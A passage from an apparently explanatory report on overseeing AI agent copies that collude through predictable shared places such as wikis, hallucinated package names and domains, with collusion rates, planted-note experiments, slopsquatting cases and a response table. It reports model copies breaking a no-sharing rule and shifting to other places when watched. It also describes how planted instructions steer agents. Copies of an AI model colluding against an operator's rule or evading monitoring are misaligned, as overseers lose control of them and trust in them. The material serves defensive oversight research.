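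Occupying a name, unlike sampling the model, can show how many people or machines act on the model's suggestion. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noticed that they repeatedly suggested "huggingface-cli". He published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan new packages probably made some of those downloads, so the number of people misled may be much smaller.

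However, registries have rules against occupying names with empty packages. PyPI counts this as name squatting and removes the packages. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes how someone used more than 250 accounts to upload 1,525 projects with no code in them in June and July 2025. The administrators found out when a user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that didn't exist. They removed all the projects, disabled the accounts and blocked the email provider. They thought the uploads might have been a rehearsal for an attack. A well-meaning defender who uploaded hundreds of empty packages would have looked much the same.

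Volunteers ran into this problem when they registered many names beginning with "mcp-", after a standard for connecting models to tools. One of the packages, from SquatGuard, is publicly labelled "a defensive registration". In the forum discussion *Slopsquatting for the common good*, someone who had tried the same thing replied that doing so broke PyPI's terms and that the volunteers should ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Another objection was that the volunteers now decided who could use those names for real projects, and that an attacker might trick them into handing one over.

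Prohibiting a name is usually the better solution. According to a help page quoted in the discussion of *PEP 752*, PyPI already prohibits "requirements.txt", which people try to install when they mistype a common command. Nobody can put code under a prohibited name, and no volunteer has to look after it. But the registry's administrators have to know which names to prohibit. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, the existing rules still let anyone register 41 of the names.

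Registering a name can also interfere with efforts to stop models from suggesting it. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes training models not to invent packages, using the registry to check whether a name is real. If an attacker registers invented names in advance, the training treats them as correct. A defender's harmless package would have the same effect unless the trainers removed it from their list of real packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead checks names while the model is writing. *LLM Ghostbusters* argues that this filtering doesn't change the model's tendency to invent names and has to run on every answer.

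These cases are good evidence that outsiders can predict and secure names before anyone uses them. They are weaker evidence about displacement, because a model that invents a package isn't trying to meet anyone, while copies that want to find each other have a reason to try again elsewhere.

### Writing first and changing the copies

De Marzo and colleagues argue that whoever writes first on a shared site can steer the agents that come later, without access to the models or their prompts. Newly coined terms are the easiest to plant because agents have no competing habits. An overseer could track copies by putting an unusual label on one page and searching for it elsewhere. But an attacker could plant instructions or false answers in the same way, which De Marzo and colleagues consider the most serious part of their findings.

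*More than Independent* shows that a single planted note can strongly affect whether copies of a model use each other's answers. In swarms of 16 Qwen3-4B copies, those that found another copy's correct answer used it 54% of the time. This rose to 75% when the researchers had planted a note that agreed with the answer, and fell to 38% when the planted note was wrong. So false notes can reduce collusion, but on a public site they would also mislead people.

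Notes can also make copies post more. Gemma's copies posted more after reading other copies' answers. Planted answers didn't have this effect on Qwen3-8B, but 16 planted notes asking for data raised posting from 79% to 88%. An overseer should therefore test any note on a private replica first. A warning that someone is reading the page might stop copies from posting, or it might send them elsewhere, as closing the page would.

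Tan and colleagues suggest weakening salience itself, either by making the copies' default titles differ or by fine-tuning models to keep to the rule. Mixing models is one way to make the titles differ. In a swarm of six Qwen3-4B, eight Qwen3-8B and two Gemma copies, two titles matched with probability 0.16, compared with a weighted average of 0.36 for the three models separately. But the collusion rate fell only from 53% to 44%. An operator could also vary the prompts, since different personas lowered agreement in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

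Spreading copies over more places makes them harder to watch, so it suits an overseer who wants fewer meetings and can accept seeing a smaller share of those that happen. An overseer who plans to occupy the favourite place should keep the defaults unchanged.

Training has to work despite large differences between models. A ban on sharing answers stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from colluding. Gemma, working in pairs, colluded in 33% to 34% of opportunities whether Tan and colleagues banned sharing answers, using shared answers, or both, so rewording the rule is unlikely to be enough.

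The work on package names suggests that the training needs varied examples. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, a model trained on a fixed set of prompts invented 10.7% of package names. Adding reworded prompts lowered the rate, although it rose again to 6.3% with ten rewordings per run. If a developer trained copies only on pages where earlier copies had met, the copies might learn to avoid just those pages. Tests after the training should include places that did not appear in it.

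### Site owners, other users and false alarms

When the predicted place belongs to someone else, the overseer should first tell the owner. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before outside researchers made it public. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A useful warning includes the affected pages and times, how the agents could write there, and a person to contact. The owner can then decide whether to close the pages, keep the logs or let the overseer watch.

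Warning owners privately before publishing a list of predicted places is safer, because attackers and copies with web access can read a published list. Churilov's list of invented names became public by mistake one day after he sent it to PyPI and the security company Socket. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered by November, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. This is weak evidence that publishing the list did not prompt registrations, because the test could detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

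People use these places too. Even on the nearly abandoned German wikis, the researchers identified three accounts in the released data as human. An overseer who occupies a domain or a package name will receive requests from strangers, whose addresses may appear in the logs. To count meetings, the overseer needs to record only the page, the time and a way to tell writers apart. The overseer can delete these records after a set time and read full messages only for a specific reason. A package that collected information from the machines that installed it would run code on strangers' computers without their informed consent. Churilov registered no names and neither installed nor ran any packages.

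The list itself can cause false alarms. Churilov checked the stored data against the live registries and had to remove 35 of the 139 names that all five models had supposedly invented. For 26 of them, the code had been correct, because some packages have one name in the registry and another inside a program. A registry that had blocked the whole list would have based a quarter of its decisions on bad evidence.

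On a busy site, the overseer can also mistake people for copies. Suppose copies write 10 of a site's 10,000 daily edits, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the human edits. It would raise about 109 alarms a day, only 9 of them correct. On a wiki that hardly anyone edits, almost any burst of activity is worth checking. Automatic blocking is therefore much riskier on busy sites, where a person should check each alarm first.

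Whoever runs a place has the clearest right to close or occupy it. Anyone can usually register an unused domain, but one that contains a company's name can raise trademark problems, so the overseer should involve the company. The terms of use of a registry or wiki also apply to defenders. Good intentions generally don't make it lawful to break into someone else's site or delete its pages. Laws differ between countries, and an overseer who plans to intercept messages needs legal advice first.

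### Matching the response to the situation

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Copies don't need to share anything | Remove write access, then test the likeliest places for ways around the block |
| Copies need a shared system that the overseer runs | Keep it open, log what they write, and agree in advance when to stop them |
| Trial runs show that copies scatter when their favourite place closes | Close it and keep sampling |
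| Trial runs show that they move together to a second place | Occupy the favourite, or close it and occupy the second |
| The place is a quiet website that belongs to someone else | Tell the owner, and ask for logs and permission to watch |
| The place is a busy public site | Tell the owner, search for distinctive names and phrases, and have a person check each alarm |
| The place is an unregistered package name | Ask the registry to prohibit it |
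| The place is an unregistered domain | Register it, together with the company if it contains a brand name |
| Copies break the rule in many different places | Train the model with varied examples, and keep watching |
| Messages show an attack under way | Stop the copies, save the logs and warn the target |
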